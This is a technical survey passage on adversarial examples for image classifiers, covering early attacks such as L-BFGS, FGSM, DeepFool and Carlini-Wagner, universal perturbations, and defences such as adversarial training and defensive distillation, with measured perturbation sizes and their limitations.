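Tramèr and colleagues also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers, so transfer is not inevitable. Later measurements show that it depends on the pair of networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related architectures, such as two sizes of the same design. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared architecture and shared training data each mattered, to a degree that depended on the attack, and warns that a low transfer rate may reflect a poor match between the two networks. The 2% for the autoencoder may also reflect a poor match, since the autoencoder was easy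 to attack directly, with an average perturbation length of 2.4.

### Pockets in the space of images

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain why adversarial examples hardly ever appear in the test set, even though nearly every image has one close to it. They conjectured that adversarial examples form pockets of extremely low probability, which random sampling almost never hits, but that these pockets are dense, "much like the rational numbers", so there is one near virtually every image. They said they did not know how often such examples occur and left the question to later research.

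The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be exact. There is a rational number between any two numbers, however close they are. A network's logits vary continuously, so if the correct class has the highest logit for an image, it also has the highest logit for every image within some small distance. For the same reason, every adversarial example with a single highest logit is surrounded by a ball of other adversarial examples. It is more useful to ask how large these regions are.

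Tabacof and Valle tested this by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images per classifier, with 100 noisy copies at each noise level. Noise as strong as the original perturbation often left the wrong label in place, and only considerably stronger noise removed it completely. Correctly classified originals kept their labels under noise much more reliably. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, measured the largest standard deviation of noise at which at least 70% of noisy copies keep their label. For the largest convolutional network Bell tried on MNIST, this was 0.79 around ordinary digits and 0.09 around adversarial ones. For a fully connected network with two layers of 100 neurons, the values were much closer, at 0.65 and 0.56. The term "pocket" therefore fits the convolutional network better than the kind of network Szegedy and colleagues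 used for their MNIST measurements.

The regions are also wide in many directions. With an L2 budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations per digit that fooled a fully connected network, about 25 of which also fooled a second such network. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2. A budget of 5 is three times the average distance to the boundary, so these counts are weak evidence about the smallest perturbations.

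*Multi-attacks* (2023) found single perturbations that, when added to more than 100 different ImageNet images, caused each to be classified with a different label chosen in advance. Under a simple model of how this is possible, the estimated number of separate class regions around every image has hundreds of digits. This is consistent with the claim that many different labels lie close to each image, although the estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

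Many researchers doubted that exotic pockets were needed to explain adversarial examples. Slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014), suggest that the network behaves exactly as it was trained to. Even ten million images leave large gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and the training objective does not reward stable labels inside those gaps. A month later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Szegedy had thus co-authored two different explanations within a year. The cause is still in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to networks storing more features than they have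 neurons.

### How close the distances came to the minimum

All these distances are upper bounds on the true minimum, and in 2013 they all came from one optimiser, L-BFGS. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later compared the L-BFGS attack with their own, *DeepFool*, measuring the length of each perturbation relative to that of the image. On two MNIST networks, the relative lengths were 0.12 and 0.25 for L-BFGS and 0.11 and 0.20 for *DeepFool*. On two CIFAR-10 networks, they were 0.024 and 0.039 for L-BFGS and 0.023 and 0.030 for *DeepFool*. The L-BFGS perturbations were therefore between 4% and 30% longer, a good result for a first attempt. *DeepFool* also gives only upper bounds, so the comparison cannot show how far either attack was from the true minimum.

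Attempts to repeat the MNIST measurements differ by more than that. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attacked networks with the same layer sizes but with rectified linear neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their average perturbation length was 2.4 for both sizes, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 for Szegedy and colleagues. (This assumes they took a square root that is missing from their printed formula for distortion. Without it, the lengths would be above 8, close to the distance between different digits.) To save time, they used one value of c for a whole dataset, which makes perturbations longer than necessary on easy images. Bell repeated the search with L-BFGS and also got 2.4 for both sizes. For the three linear classifiers, Bell got 3.4, 5.0 and 7.8, about twice the 2013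 figures.

Some of this disagreement must come from training, since Bell's most heavily penalised classifier had an error rate of 13% instead of 20%. The choice of the wrong label l is another likely source, since Szegedy and colleagues give no rule for choosing it on MNIST.

The 2013 figures show that an attacker with a budget of about 2 could change the label of a typical training digit on two small sigmoid networks, but they do not give robust accuracy at any budget. Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results for convolutional networks. The paper's only step towards a lower bound was a layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound, which was far too loose to be useful.

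### The first defences

Szegedy and colleagues tried to correct a network's blind spots by training it on adversarial examples. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced part of the pool with examples made for the current network. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The method worked only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the result. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the pixels.

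This was an early form of adversarial training, but it was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. Szegedy and colleagues did not report whether the trained network had a larger minimum distance. The Carnegie Mellon slides suggest that such training may merely move the adversarial examples elsewhere.

Gu and Rigazio did measure the length of the perturbations. They first trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits back into the originals, and it corrected at least 90% of the errors, including those from attacks on other networks. They then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as a single network. The average perturbation length needed to cause an error fell to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the defended classifiers were easier to fool than the undefended ones. This was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against a particular defence, and many later defences also failed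 against adaptive attacks.

Their second defence penalised each layer during training for how strongly its output reacted to changes in its input. The average length of the adversarial perturbations rose to about 3.0 for all four networks, from 2.4 to 2.7 without the penalty, and test error rose by up to half a percentage point. The same L-BFGS procedure found the perturbations in both cases, so a better attack might have narrowed the gap.

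Slow computation held back further experiments of this kind. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on a 2015 laptop, L-BFGS took more than two seconds to perturb one MNIST digit for a small network and more than 50 seconds to perturb one CIFAR-10 photograph for a larger one. At that speed, perturbing each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once would take about a month, and adversarial training needs new examples every time the network changes.

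## Linear approximation and the first fast L2 attacks, 2014 to 2016

L-BFGS was slow because it searched for each adversarial example through many small corrections. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because a network's loss is almost linear close to an image. If so, an attacker can use a single gradient to find which way to move the image, and can quickly make an adversarial example in one step.

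### Small changes that add up

A linear model gives an image x with n pixel values the score w·x, and adding a perturbation η changes that score by w·η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that η = ε sign(w). The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the rise is 0.8 for an MNIST digit and 151 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The rise is larger for the photograph because it has far more pixel values, and all the small changes push the score the same way.

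Part of this growth comes from the L∞ norm, because ε sign(w) has an L2 length of ε√n, which grows as pixels are added. If the L2 length is fixed at ε, the perturbation εw/‖w‖₂ raises the score the most, by ε‖w‖₂. For weights of a given typical size, this increase grows as √n.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close to it by design. Rectified linear neurons and maxout neurons, which output the largest of several linear functions, are popular because networks built from them are easy to train. Researchers also tune sigmoid networks to stay on the nearly straight part of the sigmoid curve. Near an image x, the loss J should therefore satisfy

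J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + r·∇J(x),

where ∇J is the input gradient. For an L∞ budget, the step that raises this approximation most is

x + ε sign(∇J(x)),

which they named the fast gradient sign method. For an L2 budget, the best step follows the gradient itself:

x + ε∇J(x) / ‖∇J(x)‖₂.

Researchers later called this the Fast Gradient L2 method, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Either step needs only one pass of back-propagation.

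The 2014 experiments used the sign step. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it caused an error rate of 99.9% on a linear classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, which gave its wrong labels an average confidence of 97.6%. A step of 0.25 in all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 7.0, about four times the average that Szegedy and colleagues had needed on their sigmoid networks, so these error rates are weak evidence about small L2 budgets. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, changing every colour value of a photograph by about one brightness step changed its label. At 224 × 224 pixels, that change has an L2 length of roughly 1.5.

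### Training on one-step examples

The sign step was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to make new adversarial examples throughout training as the weights changed. They minimised the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its sign-step version. The error rate of a maxout network on ordinary MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. On sign-step examples with ε = 0.25, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

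Random noise of the same size was no substitute. Networks trained with it still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples.

When the trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. A more serious limitation is that the 17.9% figure applies only to one-step attacks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, note that networks trained this way later proved vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and that training on multi-step examples made networks more robust.

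Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training on the scaled gradient, which is close to the L2 step. In theory, this lets training account for how the attack changes with the weights, which sign steps do not allow because the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere. In practice, it improved accuracy on ordinary digits less than training on sign steps did, perhaps because its examples were easier to resist.

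One-step training is still attractive because it takes little compute, but it can fail abruptly. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes networks that lose their robustness late in training and attributes this to the limited set of directions a single sign step can take. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead links the failure to gradients concentrated in a few input values, and prevents it by adapting the norm that defines the step. With a noisy start and an extra consistency term, this method reached 49.62% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Later forms of one-step training can therefore produce robustness that survives stronger attacks, unlike the 2014 form.

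### Is linearity the cause?

If networks are nearly linear, the direction of a perturbation matters most, and adversarial examples should fill broad regions instead of small pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit image along the gradient-sign direction and found that the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes ε. Linearity would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same task should learn similar weights. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose neurons respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%.

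Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's effect need not grow relative to it. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM on each version. Fooling the SVMs on 99% of test digits took a perturbation of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. This is a good objection to the idea that higher resolution alone makes a classifier vulnerable, but enlarging a picture mostly repeats existing pixel values. If the new pixels held unrelated values, many terms of w·x would cancel, so the score would grow only as √n, while the terms of w·η would all have the same sign.

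Their second objection is that a classifier can be linear and have no adversarial examples. In their example, one class of 100 × 100 images is black in the right half, the other is white there, and the left half is random noise in both. A linear SVM learns to ignore the noise. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, a change with an L2 distance of about 35 that anyone would notice. Tanay and Griffin propose that a boundary comes close to the images when it tilts along a direction in which the training images hardly vary, which it can do without losing accuracy.

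Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear approximation directly. A network of rectified linear neurons is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space, and their method finds every region that a straight line crosses. The line from an image to its sign-step example crossed many regions. On ordinarily trained MNIST networks, it crossed them a median of 1.36 times as densely as a line in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average.

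They conclude that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false. Their result rules out a strict version, in which the image and the adversarial example lie on the same linear piece. A looser version could still hold, because a gradient can become several times longer while pointing roughly the same way, so one step still works. They also found up to five times fewer crossings between linear pieces in networks trained to be robust, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

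Mathematicians have proved that one gradient step can change the label in networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) showed that, for most such networks whose layers get narrower, following the gradient over a distance of about ‖x‖₂/√d (ignoring logarithmic factors) changes the label, where d is the number of input values. Bubeck and colleagues then showed that a single step of about this length is enough for most two-layer networks. If the image has length √d, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both around 1. The gradient hardly changes until the image has moved much farther than 1, so a step of constant length is enough to change the label. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the one-step result to convolutional networks with a fixed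 number of layers and smooth activation functions. These theorems support the linear explanation for untrained networks, but training could change the result.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose another cause in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to one class. These images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. A region that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional regions correlated with higher robust accuracy, as this theory predicts, although training for robustness might cause both.

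### DeepFool

An attacker can use a linear approximation without assuming the network is linear, by recomputing the approximation after every step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their 2015 attack, DeepFool, on this idea. The fast gradient methods try to raise the loss within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, whereas DeepFool searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label.

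DeepFool starts from the two-class case in the first section, where the score is affine, f(x) = w·x + b, and the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is r = −f(x₀)w / ‖w‖₂². Reaching the boundary from x₀ requires w·r = −f(x₀). Since the size of w·r is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, r is shortest when it is parallel to w. For w = (3, 4) and f(x₀) = 10, the distance is 2 and r = (−1.2, −1.6). Neither change is possible for pixels limited to values between 0 and 1, but the published algorithm does not enforce such limits.

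With more classes, DeepFool computes the distance to each of the other classes and heads for the nearest. Let c be the current label and fₖ the logit of class k. For each k other than c, the attack computes

f′ₖ = fₖ(x) − f_c(x) and w′ₖ = ∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_c(x).

DeepFool picks the class with the smallest |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₂, which is the estimated distance to that class's decision boundary, and moves the input by |f′ₖ|w′ₖ / ‖w′ₖ‖₂². The class with the second-highest logit is not always the nearest. For example, a class that trails by 2 and has a w′ of length 4 is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 3 but has a w′ of length 10 is only 0.3 away.

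One such step reaches an affine classifier's boundary exactly. For a deep network, the attack takes the step, recomputes the logits and gradients at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

Suppose the score along a line is f(t) = (3 − t)² − 1, which reaches zero at t = 2. Starting from t = 0, the steps lead to 1.33, 1.87 and 1.99, approaching 2 without ever passing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross the decision boundary.

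If the score curves the other way, the first step can go too far. With f(t) = 4 − t² and a start at t = 1, the boundary is 1 away, but the first step has length 1.5. The label has changed, so the attack stops and reports a distance that is 50% too long. In many dimensions, the nearest boundary of the approximation may also lie in a different direction from the nearest boundary of the network. DeepFool never goes back to look for a closer point, so the distance it reports is only an upper bound on the minimum distance. This bound is looser for networks trained to be robust.

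### How much shorter the perturbations were

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the average length of a perturbation divided by the length of the image.

| Network | DeepFool, relative length | Sign method, relative length | DeepFool, time per image | L-BFGS, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.11 s | over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.05 s | over 2 s |
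| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 1.1 s | over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.22 s | over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 0.51 s, on a GPU | not reported |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 0.80 s, on a GPU | not reported |

DeepFool and L-BFGS found perturbations of almost the same length on the Network in Network classifier, but DeepFool was more than 40 times as fast. It usually needed fewer than three iterations. On GoogLeNet, the sign method's perturbations were about 25 times as long as DeepFool's (0.047 versus 0.0019).

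That gap exaggerates the weakness of a single step. The sign method used one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so the step length depended on the hardest images. DeepFool found a separate length for each image. The sign step also suits L∞ rather than L2, though if the gradient's entries were normally distributed, it would have to be only about 25% longer than the L2 step to raise a linear score by the same amount. A fair comparison would have used a single L2 step with a separate ε for each image.

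The relative lengths for photographs are close to the 1/√d scale in the random-network theorems, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for ImageNet. For MNIST, 1/√d is 0.036, and DeepFool's perturbations were three to six times longer. The theorems don't specify the constant factor, so the match for photographs may be partly luck.

### Training on perturbations of the wrong size

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues next trained the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes on perturbed images only. Training on DeepFool examples increased the average minimum distance by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% for Network in Network, while training on sign-method examples could reduce this distance. Sign-method examples also raised Network in Network's test error on unperturbed images from 11.5% to 21.2%, whereas DeepFool examples lowered it slightly, to 11.2%.

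The likely reason is that the perturbations were too large. When the group multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by two or three before training, the networks became less robust. A large enough perturbation can turn a 1 into something that really looks like a 7, and training then teaches the network to label it a 1. This does not contradict the gains that Goodfellow and colleagues reported, since they mixed in ordinary images and kept updating their examples, whereas the five extra passes reused one fixed set.

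Measured robustness also depended on the choice of attack. After a gentler round of training on sign-method examples, the sign method showed a much larger gain in robustness than DeepFool did and failed to detect an initial drop. DeepFool may also have overstated the robustness of networks trained on DeepFool examples, because the group also measured those networks' distances with DeepFool.

### Random directions and the worst direction

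Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a theorem that formalises Szegedy and colleagues' observation about random noise. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance ‖r‖₂ from an image with d input values, a perturbation in a random direction must have a length of about √d‖r‖₂ to reach it. The factor √d is 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. Carlini and Wagner fooled a CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of average length 0.17. A random perturbation would need a length of about 9 to fool the same network, nearly a third of the length of a typical image.

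The theorem also covers an attacker who is restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions but can choose the best direction inside it. The perturbation must then be √(d/m) times the minimum. With 1% of the dimensions, that is only ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four networks with 1,000 images each. For subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions, the measured lengths were on average between 0% and 10% above the prediction. In one demonstration, they changed a photograph's predicted label by adding a faint pattern of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

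For deep networks, the proof requires nearly flat boundaries, with a radius of curvature at least 5d/m times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, that ratio is more than 15,000. The experiments only went down to subspaces with a hundredth of the full dimension, where the required ratio is 500, so the factor of 55 for a single direction is less well tested than the results for subspaces. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise and again found a factor of √d for linear classifiers with random weights.

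*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance to the boundary and its curvature around CIFAR-10 test images. The attack searched for the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, and for an ordinary network the perturbations became noticeable only after the fiftieth direction. The boundary curved less in random subspaces than in those the attack had found, which fits with the √(d/m) rule being accurate for random subspaces. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it.

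### One perturbation for most images

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether adding a single vector v could change the labels a classifier gives to most photographs. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. For each image x, if the classifier gives x + v the same label as x, the algorithm runs DeepFool from x + v and adds the resulting perturbation to v. If v becomes longer than the budget, the algorithm shrinks it to fit. It repeats passes through the set until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

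The L2 budget was 7.84, about 4% of the average L2 norm of an ImageNet image. Vectors computed from 10,000 training images changed the predicted labels of the following shares of 50,000 new images.

| Network | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 85.6% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% |

These rates count every changed label, including labels that were already wrong, so subtracting them from 100% does not give robust accuracy. The budget is also more than two and a half times today's standard of 3.0. The perturbations were still hard to see, and random vectors of the same length changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

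If the boundaries around different images had unrelated orientations, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put that length at about 20,000 on the 0–255 scale, or 78 on the 0–1 scale, ten times their limit. They compared the directions from many images to their nearest boundary points and found that most of these directions lie near a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector of length 7.84 from the subspace spanned by the 100 main directions changed 38% of labels on new images. The algorithm changes more labels because it searches for the best combination of directions.

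The figure of 78 implies that most images are about 0.2 from the boundary. CaffeNet's relative length of 0.0027 converts to a length of about 0.5, or less if the group subtracted the average brightness from the images.

Universal perturbations made for one network often work on others. In the L∞ version of the experiment, a vector computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks. Training VGG-F on universal perturbations helped only a little, reducing the share of labels that a new L∞ vector could change from 93.7% to 76.2%. Repeating the procedure brought no further improvement.

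## Defensive distillation and the Carlini and Wagner attack, 2015 to 2017

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (November 2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a defence that seemed to stop adversarial examples almost completely. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner broke it with an L2 attack they built for the purpose, which researchers later used to test many other defences.

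### Training on softened labels

Distillation was originally a way to make networks smaller. A large network labels the training images with its probabilities, and a small network learns from those labels. If the large network gives an untidy 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1, the small network also learns that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and relied on the softmax temperature T, which divides the logits:

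pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature pulls the probabilities together. For two classes with logits of 5 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 and 0.51 at T = 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature T.
2. Run it on the training images, still at T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
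3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, also at T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to discourage overconfident predictions. They also showed that, for fixed logits, raising the softmax temperature T shrinks the gradients of the probabilities. They thought the weights would preserve this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

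Their test used an attack that changes few pixels by a large amount. It uses gradients to choose the pixels, sets them to a high fixed value, and stops if it has not succeeded after changing 112 values. They tried to make the network misclassify each of 100 images as each of the nine wrong classes. At T = 100, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

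This was an L0 test, so it provides little evidence about robustness to small L2 perturbations. Changing 112 MNIST pixels from black to white moves an image an L2 distance of √112, or 10.6, which is more than the distance from a typical digit to the most similar image of a different digit. The attack almost always failed even with this large a budget, so it may have been a poor attack.

Papernot and colleagues argued that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already approximately optimal for any network, but they called for tests with other attacks. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

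### Why the attacks failed

The argument about shrinking gradients holds only if the logits stay the same, but training changes them. At T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the mean L1 norm of the logits on MNIST as 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer divides these large logits.

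Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the logit of the correct class exceeds the other logit by m. The wrong class then has probability q = 1/(1 + eᵐ), and the gradient of q is proportional to q(1 − q). This factor is about 0.0025 for m = 6 and about 10⁻²⁶¹ for m = 600. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so for m = 600 the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

Papernot and colleagues had seen this effect on CIFAR-10. After distillation at T = 100, the mean size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother. But multiplying every logit by 100 makes the gradients disappear without changing which logit is highest, so the decision boundaries and the minimum distances to them stay the same. This is gradient masking, as in Biggio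 and colleagues' neural networks for PDF files.

L-BFGS makes no progress when the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner report that DeepFool fails for the same reason. They must mean a version that uses probabilities, because the version described in the previous section divides a difference in logits by the length of that difference's gradient, and multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged.

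The first successful attack on defensive distillation required only small changes to the pixel attack. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T before the softmax and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. This difference does not show that distillation weakened the network, because Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack for distilled networks.

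Dividing by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. In 2019, *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* reported success with a simple targeted gradient-sign attack, which suggests that defeating distillation did not require an elaborate attack.

### Building a stronger L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner next designed an attack to find perturbations as short as possible. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they added a loss to the distance. For a target class l, their L2 attack solves

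minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ,

where

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₗ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₗ(x′), −κ )

and Zᵢ is the logit of class i. With κ = 0, the loss is the amount by which the target trails the leading class, and it is zero once the target has caught up. It uses no softmax, so large logits do not flatten it.

The two-pixel classifier from earlier sections shows the advantage of a loss that stops at zero. The boundary is 0.6 away, and after the image has moved a distance t towards it, the target class's logit trails by 3 − 5t. The attack minimises t² + c·max(3 − 5t, 0). For any c of at least 0.24, the minimum is exactly at t = 0.6. If cross-entropy replaces f, only c = 0.48 gives t = 0.6. With c = 1, the minimum is at about t = 0.76, because cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed.

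The confidence κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the largest other logit. With κ = 1, the image in this example has to move 0.8 instead of 0.6. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to measure distances and larger values to make adversarial examples that transfer to other networks.

To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they replaced the image with a new variable w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

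Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid image, and an ordinary optimiser can change w freely. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Clipping the pixels after every step can disrupt optimisers that use momentum. Clipping them inside the loss can leave a pixel stuck beyond its limit, where its gradient is zero.

The constant c still matters for a deep network. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that worked. The resulting perturbation's length was within 5% of that found with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. When comparing losses, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, a total of 200,000 steps for one image and one target, whereas DeepFool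 usually needs fewer than three steps.

Gradient descent can also stop at a point that is not the closest adversarial example. The attack therefore restarts from random points around the original image, no farther away than the best example found so far. Finally, it applies the rounding and repair described in the first section, which never failed to restore an attack. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks but took at most a few minutes per image.

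### Seven loss functions

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit difference after testing seven losses on 1,000 images. The MNIST results below are for random targets and the tanh variable.

| Loss | Success rate | Mean reported distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Difference in probabilities, stopping at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| Difference in probabilities, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
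| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability, rescaled | 100% | 3.58 |
| Difference in logits, stopping at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
| Difference in logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

The means cover only successful attacks, so the low mean of 3.22 leaves out more than half of the images. Cross-entropy, the most common loss in earlier work, gave the largest perturbations among the losses whose attacks always succeeded.

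The numbers are labelled average L2 distortion, but they are probably squared lengths. In the main MNIST experiments, the same attack needed an average length of 1.76 for a random target, and 1.76² is 3.10, close to the 3.47 here. For the easiest target, it needed an average length of 1.36, and 1.36² is 1.85, close to the 1.94 here. If they are squared lengths, cross-entropy made the perturbations about 12% longer than the logit difference did, rather than the 25% the label implies.

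Carlini and Wagner attribute the problem to the constant c, which weights the loss against the distance from the original image. The attack changes the image only if c times the gradient of the loss outweighs the distance penalty. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times larger. A value of c high enough to start the attack therefore leaves the distance penalty with almost no effect later on. But the target class's logit changes almost linearly between the two images, with a correlation above 0.9, so one value of c works for the whole path.

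This explanation is convincing for losses that use the target's probability directly, but less so for the standard cross-entropy, −log pₗ. In exact arithmetic, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is large at the start of the attack, when pₗ is close to zero, and shrinks as pₗ approaches 1. The tiny gradients may have come from the way the loss was computed. The overshoot in the two-pixel example may also explain the longer perturbations.

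### Distances on ordinary and distilled networks

The main comparison used 1,000 images per dataset. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 wrong classes per image instead of trying all 999. All distances in the table are mean L2 lengths.

| Dataset and target | DeepFool, ordinary network | New attack, ordinary network | New attack, distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.7 |
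| MNIST, random | – | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, hardest | – | 2.60 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, random | – | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | – | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.91 | 0.32 | – |
| ImageNet, random | – | 0.96 | – |
| ImageNet, hardest | – | 2.22 | – |

DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 times as large in L2 norm as those of the Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST, five times as large on CIFAR-10 and nearly three times as large on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and images it already misclassified counted as a distance of zero for the easiest target. The Carlini and Wagner attack's mean distance on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images is therefore closer to 0.21 than to the reported 0.17.

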